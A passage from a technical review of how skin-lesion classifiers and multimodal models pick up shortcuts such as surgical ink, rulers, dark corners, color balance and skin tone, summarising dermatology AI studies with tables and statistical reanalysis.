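where $x_1^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th image with the artifact and $x_0^{(i)}$ the same image without it. An average can hide a lot. If ink raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount, $\bar{\Delta}$ is zero although the model relies heavily on ink, so one should look at the individual differences too.

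Jin and Ghassemi used three sets of dermoscopic images: ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2, which has only 200 images. Their classifiers responded more strongly to ink, rulers and patches than to other artifacts. A person decides to put each of these next to a lesion, so the result fits the idea that clinicians' decisions create the association. But these marks and objects are also bold, colorful or sharp-edged, and a network might respond to them for that reason alone.

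The method depends on the edit changing nothing else, and diffusion models do not reliably achieve this. Rahman and colleagues built a diffusion model with a separate control for each of seven diagnostic features in dermoscopic images. When they turned up pigmentation, a second network's score for pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but its score for blue-whitish veil, a different feature, rose by 7.2. In an early test, before the team corrected the model's starting noise, about four fifths of the generated images also had an average color outside the range that covers 99% of real images. Their model generates whole images, while Jin and Ghassemi edit existing ones, so the problem may well be smaller for ink and rulers. But if the skin turns slightly redder whenever the model adds a ruler, the redness causes part of the measured effect.

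Sizikova and colleagues add that a diffusion model trained on a small number of patient images may copy the biases of its dataset. If most of the ink in its training images surrounds melanomas, a model asked to add ink to a mole might also darken the mole slightly. The classifier's score would then rightly rise because the mole is darker.

Their own tool avoids this by building a three-dimensional model of skin with a lesion, placing a ruler in the scene and rendering the picture. It can then render the same scene without the ruler. The tool also simulates calibration charts, dark frames, hair and blood vessels, but not ink. In the published dataset, rulers appear only with small lesions, so that the ruler doesn't cover the lesion. This doesn't affect comparisons between renderings of the same scene with and without a ruler, but a classifier trained on these images could learn to associate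 rulers with small lesions.

Jin and Ghassemi also used bounding boxes to separate the lesion from its background. Classifiers trained on whole images did better than those trained on only the lesion or only the background. This is compatible with the ink study, in which cropping made the classifier more accurate, because Winkler and colleagues cropped test images for an already trained classifier, while Jin and Ghassemi changed the training images. Ink also had no connection with the diagnosis in Winkler and colleagues' test set. A shortcut in the background raises accuracy on test images from the same source, but so does legitimate information such as the contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin. The better results with whole images therefore don't show which of the two the classifiers were using.

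Results from images with the lesion removed also need careful interpretation. *CAMEO* cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate on such images, and treats artifacts as the likely reason. But if a box covers the lesion and scales with it, the box shows the lesion's size, so a classifier could recognize large lesions without any ink or ruler.

In a further experiment, Jin and Ghassemi filtered the images by frequency and found that low frequencies are essential for predicting melanoma. Low frequencies are the gradual changes across a picture, such as broad areas of color, and high frequencies are the fine details, such as a hair or the tick marks on a ruler. This result doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because blurring a picture removes the tick marks but leaves a thick purple line or a yellow patch visible as a smudge of color.

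### Looking for the marks inside a network

The experiments so far compare only a network's inputs and outputs. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, examine its individual neurons instead. For each neuron, their method finds the images that activate it most and crops each one to the part responsible. A second model, such as CLIP, turns each crop $x$ into a vector $\mathcal{F}(x)$, and the average of these vectors describes the neuron:

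$$
\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k}\mathcal{F}(x)
$$

where $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of crops for neuron $k$. Thirty crops per neuron were enough in tests on everyday photographs. Because CLIP places texts in the same space as images, a researcher can type "ruler" and look for the neurons whose vectors are most similar to that word. The researcher first subtracts each neuron's similarity to an empty phrase, which removes matches that any text would produce.

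A network may contain a ruler neuron that has little effect on its predictions, so SemanticLens also estimates how much each neuron contributes to a particular prediction. It can then trace the neuron back to the training images that activate it. A developer can look up the diagnoses of those images to check whether rulers and diagnosis are associated in the training data, a question that the two studies by Winkler and colleagues had to leave open.

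To audit a classifier, the researcher lists valid and spurious concepts, and the method checks which neurons match each list. Neurons that match neither count as unexpected. Dreyer and colleagues apply this method to melanoma classification, using the ABCDE rule as the standard for valid concepts. The rule adds E, for evolving, to the four signs of the ABCD rule, although a single picture can't show change over time.

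Scale bars and blue plasters are clearly spurious cues, since neither is part of the lesion. Red skin is harder to classify because it may come from rubbing, a recent biopsy or the pressure of the lens, but some melanomas also have little pigment and look pink or red. A neuron that responds to redness could be detecting irritated skin in one picture and a tumor in another. The search also depends on CLIP, which learned mostly from ordinary web images and may not recognize everything in a dermoscopic picture. A match is therefore a good reason to test a cue by adding or removing it, but it can't replace that test.

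### How often the marks appear

Wegley and colleagues went through the 25,331 dermoscopic images of ISIC 2019, a widely used training set, and outlined the artifacts they found:

| Artifact | Images | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners or borders | 9,187 | 36.3% |
| Ruler marks | 3,445 | 13.6% |
| Ink | 621 | 2.5% |

An image can appear in more than one row. The dark borders don't reflect a clinician's decision about the lesion. The ink count is probably the most reliable of the three, because annotators outlined the ink by hand and three reviewers checked all the outlines. A neural network drafted the ruler outlines, and people corrected them where necessary. On HAM10000, that network labeled 98% of pixels correctly for hair and rulers, but a high score is easier to reach when most pixels show neither. Its outlines had a Jaccard index of 0.65, meaning the area shared by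 the predicted and true outlines was 65% of the area they covered together.

The ruler share is more than twice the roughly 6% calculated from Rieger and colleagues' count. The two teams used different ISIC data and methods, so both numbers could be right, but a ruler frequency from one ISIC dataset shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

These counts show how common the artifacts are, but not whether they are associated with malignancy. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the 25,331 lesions are malignant. If 207 of the 621 inked lesions were malignant and 414 benign, $\lambda$ would be 1 and the presence of ink would not help a network predict malignancy. If the same 621 lesions were instead 414 malignant and 207 benign, $\lambda$ would be 4.

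Anyone could find the true value for ink by matching the outlines to the published diagnoses of the ISIC 2019 training images, because each outline's file name contains the name of the original image. This would be quick, but rulers would take longer because their outlines share files with those of hairs.

Because so few of the images contain ink, an ordinary test would miss the problem. In a random test set of 5,000 images from this collection, about 120 would contain ink. Even if ink changed half of the model's answers on those images from right to wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.2 percentage points. A developer would have to report results for the inked images separately to notice the effect.

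### What should carry over to clinical photographs

Surgeons outline a mole for the same reasons whether a colleague then photographs it with a phone or through a dermatoscope, and the German hospital's melanoma photographs show that rulers are used in ordinary clinical photography too. The association between marks and suspicion should therefore also hold in ordinary photographs, at least those taken in clinics. Pictures that people take at home will seldom contain surgical ink, so a model that lowers its malignancy score when ink is absent could score them too low.

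The size of the effect is much less certain, partly because marks take up less of a clinical photograph. The skin in the simulator by Sizikova and colleagues is 20 mm across, a plausible width for a dermoscopic image. When software shrinks such an image to 299 by 299 pixels, as DeepDerm does, an ink line 1 mm wide becomes about 15 pixels wide. In a phone picture that shows 10 cm of skin, the same line is about 3 pixels wide. A tick mark 0.2 mm wide goes from 3 pixels to less than one and may disappear. But a ruler in a phone picture is often a whole strip of paper or plastic, which is larger and more distinctive than a row of tick marks. Ink might therefore matter less in clinical photographs than in dermoscopic images, and rulers could matter more or less.

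The lesions differ as well. Both studies by Winkler and colleagues compared melanomas with nevi, while DDI and similar collections contain many carcinomas and benign growths other than nevi. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) tested classifiers trained on dermoscopic images on two sets of clinical photographs, but it excluded basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas. Ink may not raise the score of a scaly patch on the scalp as much as it raises that of a mole.

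The uncertainty is even greater for LMMs, because they were trained on different data, in which surgical ink may have appeared mainly in captioned medical pictures. The ink experiment would be easy to repeat on them with a phone and a surgical pen, but it would need either many more lesions or a model that outputs a malignancy score. If the effect were a tenth of what Winkler and colleagues found, only about four of 107 nevi would change from "benign" to "malignant", and a researcher with only the written answers could easily mistake that for chance.

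## Camera effects, color, hair and surrounding skin

Some cues appear in a picture without anyone adding them. A dermatoscope's round lens leaves dark corners, the lighting tints the skin, and the patient's hair, freckles and wrinkles surround the lesion. The main experiments on these cues all tested image-only classifiers, mostly on dermoscopic images, though one audit also used clinical photographs.

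### Training on pictures with the lesion hidden

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, measured how well a network can learn to recognize melanoma without seeing the lesion. They used 2,594 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The images show melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless wart-like growths. The team hid more and more of each image, which measured 299 by 299 pixels:

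1. They turned the pixels inside the lesion black, leaving its outline visible.
2. They put a black box over the lesion, which hid the outline but still showed roughly how big the lesion was.
3. They enlarged every smaller box to 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the picture, to hide the size as well.

For each version, they trained a new network on images altered that way and tested it on other images with the same alteration. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated these experiments with the background erased. They replaced each pixel outside the lesion with the average value at that position across the training images, so that every picture had the same background. The table gives the AUCs from both papers.

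| What the network saw | ISIC | ISIC, background erased | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas | The same, background erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

With most of the picture covered, the network still ranked a melanoma above a benign lesion 71% of the time (AUC 0.711). When the team fed it completely black images as a check, the AUC fell to 0.5, as it should. They point out that 0.711 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists reached in an earlier study. That comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, which contained only melanomas and nevi.

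The boxes did not completely hide the lesion's size. A lesion too big for the 250-pixel box had a bigger one, and the box moved with any lesion that was off center. When every picture had the same background, so that only the box could differ, the network still reached 0.670 with the fitted boxes and 0.598 with the large ones. Part of the 0.711 therefore probably comes from the box, and the rest must come from the strip of skin around it, including any hair, ink or dark corners.

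This is good evidence that ISIC images contain information about the diagnosis outside the lesion. It doesn't show that a normally trained classifier uses that information, because these networks had little else to learn from. A classifier that can also see the lesion may rely on the lesion instead.

Two of the results are closer to the normal case, in which the network can see the lesion, though neither identifies the cue. Erasing the background around a fully visible lesion lowered AUC by 4.8 points on ISIC, so the network trained on ordinary images apparently got some benefit from the background. On the Atlas lesions graded hardest to diagnose, hiding the lesion made no real difference to the score, which suggests that even the network that could see those lesions learned little from them.

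Bissoto and colleagues looked for shortcuts by labeling seven artifacts by hand in every image, including hair, dark corners and gel bubbles. Each had only a modest correlation with malignancy, but weak cues can add up. If five independent cues each have a $\lambda$ of 1.3, the presence of all five in a picture multiplies its odds of cancer by $1.3^5$, or about 3.7. The team thinks the networks more probably picked up subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. If so, testing visible artifacts one at a time will miss part of the problem.

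### Benign and malignant versions of the same lesion

Finding out what a trained classifier relies on requires changing the images while keeping the classifier fixed. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, without deciding in advance which cues to test. The final version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

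They audited five classifiers: DeepDerm, ModelDerm, the phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), and a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 ISIC competition. For each one they trained a generator, a network that redraws a picture so that the classifier gives it a chosen score. The results are called counterfactual images, because they show how the picture could have looked to get a different answer. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original picture and $G$ the generator, training pushes $G$ towards two conditions:

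$$
f(G(x,c))\approx \frac{c}{10}+0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(G(x,c),c_x)\approx x
$$

Here $c$ is a whole number from 0 to 9 that sets the target score, and $c_x$ is the number that matches the original picture's score. For example, $c = 8$ means a target malignancy score of about 0.85. The second condition requires the generator to turn the altered picture back into the original, which discourages it from drawing a different lesion. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real, which keeps them realistic.

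DeGrave and colleagues changed the method so that the generator would alter only what affects the classifier's score. In the older version, the discriminator compared a generated picture with real pictures with the same score. If many high-scoring pictures showed hair, the generator could learn to add hair even when the classifier ignored it. The team instead compared the generated pictures with all real pictures, which removes that incentive. They also relaxed the second condition considerably, because the alterations had to be big enough for people to see.

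The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each original, on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, cancels out any change the generator makes to every picture. The team kept an original only if its pairs passed the checks for all five classifiers. That left 92 clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k (a collection drawn from online dermatology atlases) and 100 dermoscopic images from ISIC.

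Two dermatologists then reviewed the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version that classifier had scored as malignant. For each pair, they first said which picture looked more like melanoma, then noted every difference they could see. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs and afterwards mostly chose from a list compiled from those answers. A feature counted as pointing to malignancy if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one.

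### What the dermatologists saw

In the clinical photographs, the most common difference for every classifier was that the malignant version had a darker lesion. Malignant versions also tended to show more colors within the lesion, a recognized sign of melanoma. The second most common difference was that they had darker skin around the lesion. This darkening sometimes formed a rim that in effect enlarged the lesion, sometimes deepened a shadow, and sometimes covered all the visible skin. It was most prominent for the competition classifier, which was trained only on dermoscopic images of light skin. The generator can't separate skin tone from lighting, so either could explain the darker skin.

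In the dermoscopic images, a darker lesion again made a malignant prediction more likely, except with ModelDerm, where it made a benign one more likely. ModelDerm had never trained on dermoscopic images. DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD also responded to an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of brown lines that dermatologists look for too. But hair usually made a benign prediction more likely, and a pinker background affected the predictions of most classifiers. Background pinkness differed in up to 42% of the competition classifier's pairs.

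The effect of a feature could reverse between the two image types. Hair sometimes shifted predictions toward malignancy in clinical photographs, and the effect of redness in the surrounding skin also depended on the classifier and the image type.

The team considered the use of lesion color and pigment patterns largely sound, because dermatologists use the same signs in the same direction. They considered dependence on lighting and color balance almost certainly undesirable. Brown spots, hair and skin grooves fall in between. They may reflect something about the patient, but the team found no dermatological literature establishing that they are commonly used as signs. In one case, Scanoma classified a benign lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

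How often a feature differs in the pairs is only a rough guide to how much it matters. A conspicuous change gets noted more often than a faint one with a larger effect, and a feature that rarely appears in the images, such as a colored patch, will rarely be noted. Several features also change together within a pair. In his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) words some of the findings more cautiously than the preprint does, saying that secondary lesion features "may factor into" a decision. That caution seems right for any feature that hasn't been tested separately.

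Agreement with dermatologists didn't guarantee accuracy either. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which version looked like melanoma, but other classifiers in the audit were better at detecting melanoma.

### Small shifts in color

Color is easy to change by itself, so DeGrave and colleagues checked their findings by tinting all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their ISIC set in a range of hues. Pinker tints lowered DeepDerm's malignancy scores and raised Scanoma's, consistent with the image pairs. The largest change, a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score, was enough to change the verdict on a lesion near the threshold. This is the most convincing part of the audit because nothing but the tint changed, though the test covered only dermoscopic images.

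Healio's *researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) describes a letter in which researchers searched for the slight color-balance changes most likely to make a network misclassify lesions. Their algorithm tried many changes and kept refining the most effective ones. Some of these changes caused misclassifications, and so did rotating the image. The network had similar weaknesses after the researchers retrained it on different data.

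An algorithm that searches for failures will find even rare ones, so the letter doesn't show how often a clinic's lamps would change a diagnosis. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* gives a better idea of how common such failures are.

In the stress tests, simple transformations such as rotation led the classifiers to misclassify 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset. Their predictions were also inconsistent across repeated photographs taken in the same setting.

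Sensitivity to rotation is almost certainly instability and not a shortcut, since melanomas have no characteristic orientation. Sensitivity to color balance could be either. If one hospital contributed most of the melanomas in a training set and its camera produced pinkish images, a pink tint would predict melanoma in that data. The same tint has opposite effects on DeepDerm and Scanoma, which fits this explanation because different training sets can contain different accidental correlations, but nobody has traced either effect to its source.

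Barata, Celebi and Marques already reported in *Improving Dermoscopy Image Classification Using Color Constancy* (2015) that changes of lighting or camera alter the colors of dermoscopic images and often make classification worse. This problem may well be more serious for clinical photographs. A dermatoscope provides its own light, whereas phone pictures, according to the review *Skin Cancer Classification With Deep Learning*, vary greatly in lighting, zoom and perspective.

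### Dark corners, removed and added

Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, sorted 10,250 images by whether they had dark corners. They trained a network on images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images with them, half of which showed melanomas. They then painted over the corners in the test images with software that fills gaps using the surrounding pixels. In a separate experiment, they left the test images unchanged and added artificial dark corners to the training images.

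The results are most striking for the 846 test images with large corners. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

| Training images | Test images | Melanomas detected (of 423) | Other lesions called benign (of 423) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corners | Original | 419 | 4 | 0.58 |
| No corners | Corners painted over | 305 | 212 | 0.68 |
| Realistic corners added | Original | 165 | 338 | 0.63 |

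When images had large dark corners, the network classified nearly every lesion as melanoma. Painting over the corners corrected about 200 false positives but caused the network to miss over 100 melanomas. Small corners had hardly any effect. Pewton and colleagues cite an earlier test by Sies and colleagues, in which a commercial classifier's specificity fell significantly only when the corners were large.

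The network's training images had no dark corners, so it can't have learned to associate them with melanoma. It may have treated any large dark area as a sign of melanoma, since melanomas are often dark. If so, this is a case of instability on unfamiliar images. In the audit, deeper shadows in clinical photographs could similarly raise the malignancy score.

However, a network trained on the usual data could learn to use dark corners as a shortcut. Pewton and colleagues started from a collection with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. In that collection, 2,062 melanomas had dark corners. They had to add 1,493 images to get the same number of other lesions with dark corners, so the original collection must have contained only about 569. That puts $\lambda$ at about 3.6. Lesion size may be part of the reason. A doctor can often zoom in until the corners disappear, but not if the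 lesion is too big to fit in the closer view, and melanomas tend to be bigger than moles.

Pewton and colleagues conclude that the network trained with added corners learned to ignore them. The table doesn't really support this for large corners, since that network missed 258 of 423 melanomas. Its errors seem to have shifted from false positives towards false negatives, with only a small gain in AUC. Corners also explain only part of the network's poor performance on these images. Its AUC was 0.88 on images without corners and 0.61 on the whole test set, and painting over the corners raised the AUC on the whole set only to 0.65.

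### What surrounding skin can reveal about the patient

Cropping the picture to the lesion, an obvious response to all this, would discard signs of sun damage and the surrounding skin that serves as a reference for the lesion's color. It would also remove hair and skin grooves, which may indicate the part of the body. Grooves, for example, can show that a mole is on a palm or sole. *DDI-COCO* (2024) gives every clinical photograph in DDI a color contrast score to test how contrast itself affects malignancy detection by three networks.

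The experiments with erased backgrounds suggest how much performance classifiers lose when the surrounding skin is removed. As with Jin and Ghassemi's whole-image classifiers, it is impossible to tell from the ISIC results alone whether the gain comes from real information or shortcuts. The Atlas results are more useful because a quirk found only in ISIC images should stop helping on another collection. Including the background raised AUC by 6.4 points on the Atlas, compared with 4.8 on ISIC.

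Some of that benefit may come from real diagnostic information, but the two collections could also share artifacts, as Bissoto and colleagues suspect. The Atlas also came without lesion outlines, so the team had to generate them by computer, and an inaccurate outline would erase part of the lesion along with the background. A clinic could test this by photographing every patient with the same camera, light and distance before anyone marks the skin. If whole images still gave better results than cropped ones, the advantage would most likely come from the patient's skin rather than the way someone took the picture.

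## Skin tone and the examples placed in the prompt

One possible shortcut is for a model to use skin tone as evidence of malignancy, so that the same lesion would get a different answer on different skin. This is different from making more mistakes on dark skin than on light skin, and a model can do either without the other.

### What would show each claim

Error rates show whether a model is less accurate for one skin tone than another, provided the lesions in the two groups are equally hard to classify. The most direct test of whether the model uses skin tone is to recolor the skin in a photograph, leave the lesion unchanged and see whether the answer changes. However, a changed answer could also mean that the model uses the skin only as a reference for the lesion's color. A weaker test is to compare how often the model answers "malignant" in two groups with the same share of cancers.

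Cirone (2024), in *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models*, darkened the pigment of a benign lesion in a clinical photograph, and both GPT-4 Vision and LLaVA, an open large multimodal model, then classified it as melanoma. But dermatologists also use dark pigment as a sign of melanoma, and each prompt in the study had only three images.

The two problems also affect the scores differently. If a model subtracts the same amount from the score of every lesion on dark skin, the AUC within that group doesn't change, as in the ruler example, but the model detects fewer cancers and raises fewer false alarms in that group. If the model instead has trouble seeing lesions on dark skin, the AUC within that group falls, and the share of lesions it calls malignant may rise or fall.

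### Accuracy gaps since 2022

The best-known performance gaps between skin tones come from the study that introduced DDI, in which Daneshjou and colleagues tested three image-only classifiers on clinical photographs. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Classifier | AUC, FST I–II | AUC, FST V–VI | Cancers detected, FST I–II (of 49) | Cancers detected, FST V–VI (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
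| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 20 | 6 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 34 | 11 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | almost none | almost none |

The differences in detection for ModelDerm and DeepDerm are too large to attribute to chance. The AUC differences are less certain because the two groups' confidence intervals overlap for all three classifiers.

DeepDerm shows both patterns. It ranked lesions on dark skin no better than chance, and it called far fewer of them malignant than lesions on light skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives F1 scores for the same light and dark groups. Together with the sensitivities, these imply that DeepDerm wrongly called about 101 of the 159 benign lesions on light skin malignant, and about 51 of 159 on dark skin. It therefore called about 65% of all lesions on light skin malignant and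 30% of those on dark skin, although the true share of malignant lesions was nearly the same in both groups.

Low contrast between the lesion and the skin may better explain this. It would also happen if DeepDerm treated dark skin as a sign of a benign lesion, but in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, the "malignant" versions of clinical photographs tended to have darker surrounding skin, which is evidence against that explanation.

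The rare cancers in the dark group account for part of the gap. In the 2021 version, ModelDerm's AUC among common diseases only is 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin, so its gap disappears. DeepDerm still detected 71% of common cancers on light skin and 31% (5 of 16) on dark skin, but the dark-skin sample is small.

Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin. The majority vote of the three who saw the photographs detected 93% of common cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin, but this gap does not show that they used dark skin as evidence against cancer. Further training on DDI raised DeepDerm's AUC to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, so the photographs contain enough information for a model to do better.

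Later measurements of image models differ in the size of the gap and even its direction. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports a pooled AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. On the MIDAS photographs, however, Chiou and colleagues found that ModelDerm did slightly better on FST III–VI (F1 score 0.57) than on FST I–II (0.53).

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tested four image encoders on DDI. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the output of each. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst of the three skin-type groups. The encoder trained on skin cancer images did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder, did worst on the darkest.

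Chance alone will produce a gap between the best and worst groups, because the gap can never be negative. Each group had 55 to 77 test photographs, of which perhaps 15 to 20 showed cancers. By a rough calculation, a model with equal true accuracy in all three groups would show an average gap of about 0.12 in a test of this size. The four gaps are therefore weak evidence of an effect of skin tone, and Kunwor and colleagues call the analysis underpowered. They argue that an unfamiliar mix of diseases does more harm than unfamiliar skin, but they base this on a comparison of tasks with different categories.

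### Changing the examples in the prompt

To test whether a model can use group membership as evidence, a researcher can deliberately make membership informative about the diagnosis. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) does this for image-only classifiers by skewing the training sets by age and sex and keeping the test set balanced. Researchers outside OpenAI can't retrain GPT-4o, but they can skew the examples in its prompt, as Xu and colleagues did with skin type in *BiasICL*.

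The examples came from the 311 DDI photographs of light and dark skin that were not in the 104-image test set. This pool had the same balance of skin groups and diagnoses as the test set. Each prompt to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained questions about a batch of test photographs.

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the model answers "malignant" for test photograph $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the same for an example's correct label. Let $g$ be 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. The measures compare what the model answers ($A$) with what the examples show ($B$):

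$$
A=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f(x)]\qquad\qquad B=\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[y]
$$

$$
\Delta A=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f(x)\mid g=1]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f(x)\mid g=0]
$$

$$
\Delta B=\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[y\mid g=1]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[y\mid g=0]
$$

$A$ is the share of test photographs that the model calls malignant, and $B$ is the share of malignant examples. $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the differences in these shares between dark and light skin.

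| Measure | What the researchers vary | What they observe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label bias | $B$, with the number of examples fixed | $A$ |
| Group majority label bias | $\Delta B$, with the number of examples fixed | $\Delta A$ |
| In-context-learning bias | the number of examples, with $\Delta B=0$ and $B$ as in the test set | $\Delta A$ |

All three models showed majority label bias on the skin photographs. The rate at which they answered "malignant" rose almost linearly with the number of malignant examples in the prompt. This bias is unrelated to skin tone, but it means a prompt with half malignant examples will probably produce too many false alarms at a clinic where most lesions are benign.

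The group majority label bias meets all three conditions for a shortcut. When malignant examples were more common in one skin group than in the other, the models were more likely to call new photographs from that group malignant. The difference between the groups reached about 30 percentage points in each model, or about 16 of the 52 test photographs in a group. Skin type was correlated with the label in the prompt but not in the test set, and the models still relied on it.

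The models could do this without learning an explicit rule about skin tone, and the effect on the patient would be the same. They might copy the label of whichever example looks most like the new photograph, and a lesion on dark skin will usually look most like another lesion on dark skin. The models could also tell the two skin groups apart very accurately without any examples. On chest X-rays, where they were worse at recognizing the patient's sex, skewing the examples by sex moved the answers by only about 10 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that skewed examples sway a model more when it can recognize the groups involved. That is plausible, but skin photographs and X-rays differ in many other ways.

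### Balanced examples

Giving both skin groups the same share of malignant examples did not fully prevent models from answering "malignant" more often for FST V–VI. Without examples, GPT-4o called lesions malignant about equally often in both groups. With balanced examples, it did so about 10 percentage points more often for FST V–VI. Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a difference of about 20 points in the same direction without examples, and balanced examples reduced it modestly. The team excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from this comparison because it refused too often.

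Adding examples to the prompt also raised GPT-4o's F1 score for dark skin and lowered it for light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or an equal mix. If the examples taught the model what cancers look like on a particular skin tone, light-skin examples should have helped most with light skin. Nobody has established the reason for this pattern, though one proposed explanation involves surgical ink.

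GPT-4o's higher F1 score for dark skin may partly reflect its extra "malignant" answers rather than better recognition of cancers. F1 ignores correctly classified benign lesions, so a model can sometimes raise it by answering "malignant" more often. In a group of 52 photographs with 13 cancers, calling every lesion malignant would give an F1 of 0.40, while detecting only 3 of the cancers with no false alarms would give 0.38.

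### How much 13 cancers can show

Each skin tone group has only about 13 cancers and 39 benign lesions, so one changed answer moves sensitivity by 7.7 percentage points or specificity by 2.6. A model that detects 10 of 13 cancers has a sensitivity of 77%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 92%.

The 10-point difference in GPT-4o's answers corresponds to about five photographs. If the model classifies around 40% of lesions as malignant, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 52 is also about 10 points, so another set of patients could easily show no difference. Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times, drawing and ordering the examples afresh each time but keeping the same test photographs. Their error bars therefore include variation from the choice of examples but not from the choice of patients.

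The 30-point shift is much stronger evidence. It comes from comparing answers to the same test photographs under different prompts, so neither the rarity of cancers on dark skin nor an unlucky choice of patients can explain it. It also appears in three models from different companies. Its size could well differ with other patients or prompts, but these models almost certainly used skin type, or something correlated with it, when the examples made it informative. However, the companies have since replaced all three models.

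### Tests of newer models

In early 2026, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 656 DDI photographs. They asked for the three most likely diagnoses, without giving examples, and awarded 3 points if the correct one came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if it was missing. The mean scores for malignant lesions were:

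| Model | FST I–II | FST III–IV | FST V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Scores drop sharply on dark skin, but the mix of diseases also differs greatly between the two groups. Common diagnoses make up 42 of the 49 cancers in the light group and 16 of the 48 in the dark group. If the models never named an uncommon cancer and did equally well on common ones whatever the skin tone, ChatGPT's score on light skin would imply a score of 0.53 on dark skin, which is below its actual 0.69. Gemini's would imply 0.82, which is above its actual 0.65. The mix of diseases could therefore explain all of ChatGPT's gap and most of Gemini's. Comparing scores on the common cancers alone would largely settle whether it does.

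Bhagwat and colleagues also resubmitted every photograph with a sentence stating the patient's skin type, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Stating it correctly didn't significantly improve accuracy. When the prompt described light skin as dark or dark skin as light, ChatGPT left the correct cancer off its list for 63 of 97 malignant lesions, compared with 55 when the prompt didn't mention skin type. It missed ten cancers it had previously listed and listed two it had previously missed ($p=0.043$). Gemini's misses rose only from 42 to 43.

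ChatGPT's result is suggestive at best. The team asked each question once, so some of those twelve changes may be ordinary variation between two replies to the same prompt. The experiment also tests the effect of words in the prompt, whereas a shortcut based on skin tone would come from the picture. A response can leave out the correct cancer but still list another one, so it would be more relevant to measure whether stating "dark skin" changes how often the models list any cancer. The team has published its processed outputs, so others can check this.

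Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, took 460 biopsied lesions from MILK10K, a collection that pairs dermoscopic images with clinical close-ups. They chose 92 lesions from each of five skin tone classes and found no significant differences in F1 when GPT-5.2 classified them as benign or malignant. The published rates for the dermoscopic images alone can be turned back into counts:

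| Skin tone | Cancers detected | Benign lesions called malignant | All lesions called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two darkest classes | 70 of 86 (81%) | 49 of 98 (50%) | 65% |
| Three lightest classes | 60 of 144 (42%) | 54 of 132 (41%) | 41% |

GPT-5.2 detected nearly twice the share of cancers on darker skin than on lighter skin, a difference far too large to be chance. False alarms rose by only 9 points, though they would be expected to rise about as much as detections if the model had scored every image of dark skin higher. It seems to have recognized these particular cancers better, perhaps because the skin-tone classes contain different diseases. When the model listed three possible diagnoses for the same images, its recall varied much less, from 81% to 95% across the five classes, so the apparent effect of skin tone depends heavily on what the model is asked to do.

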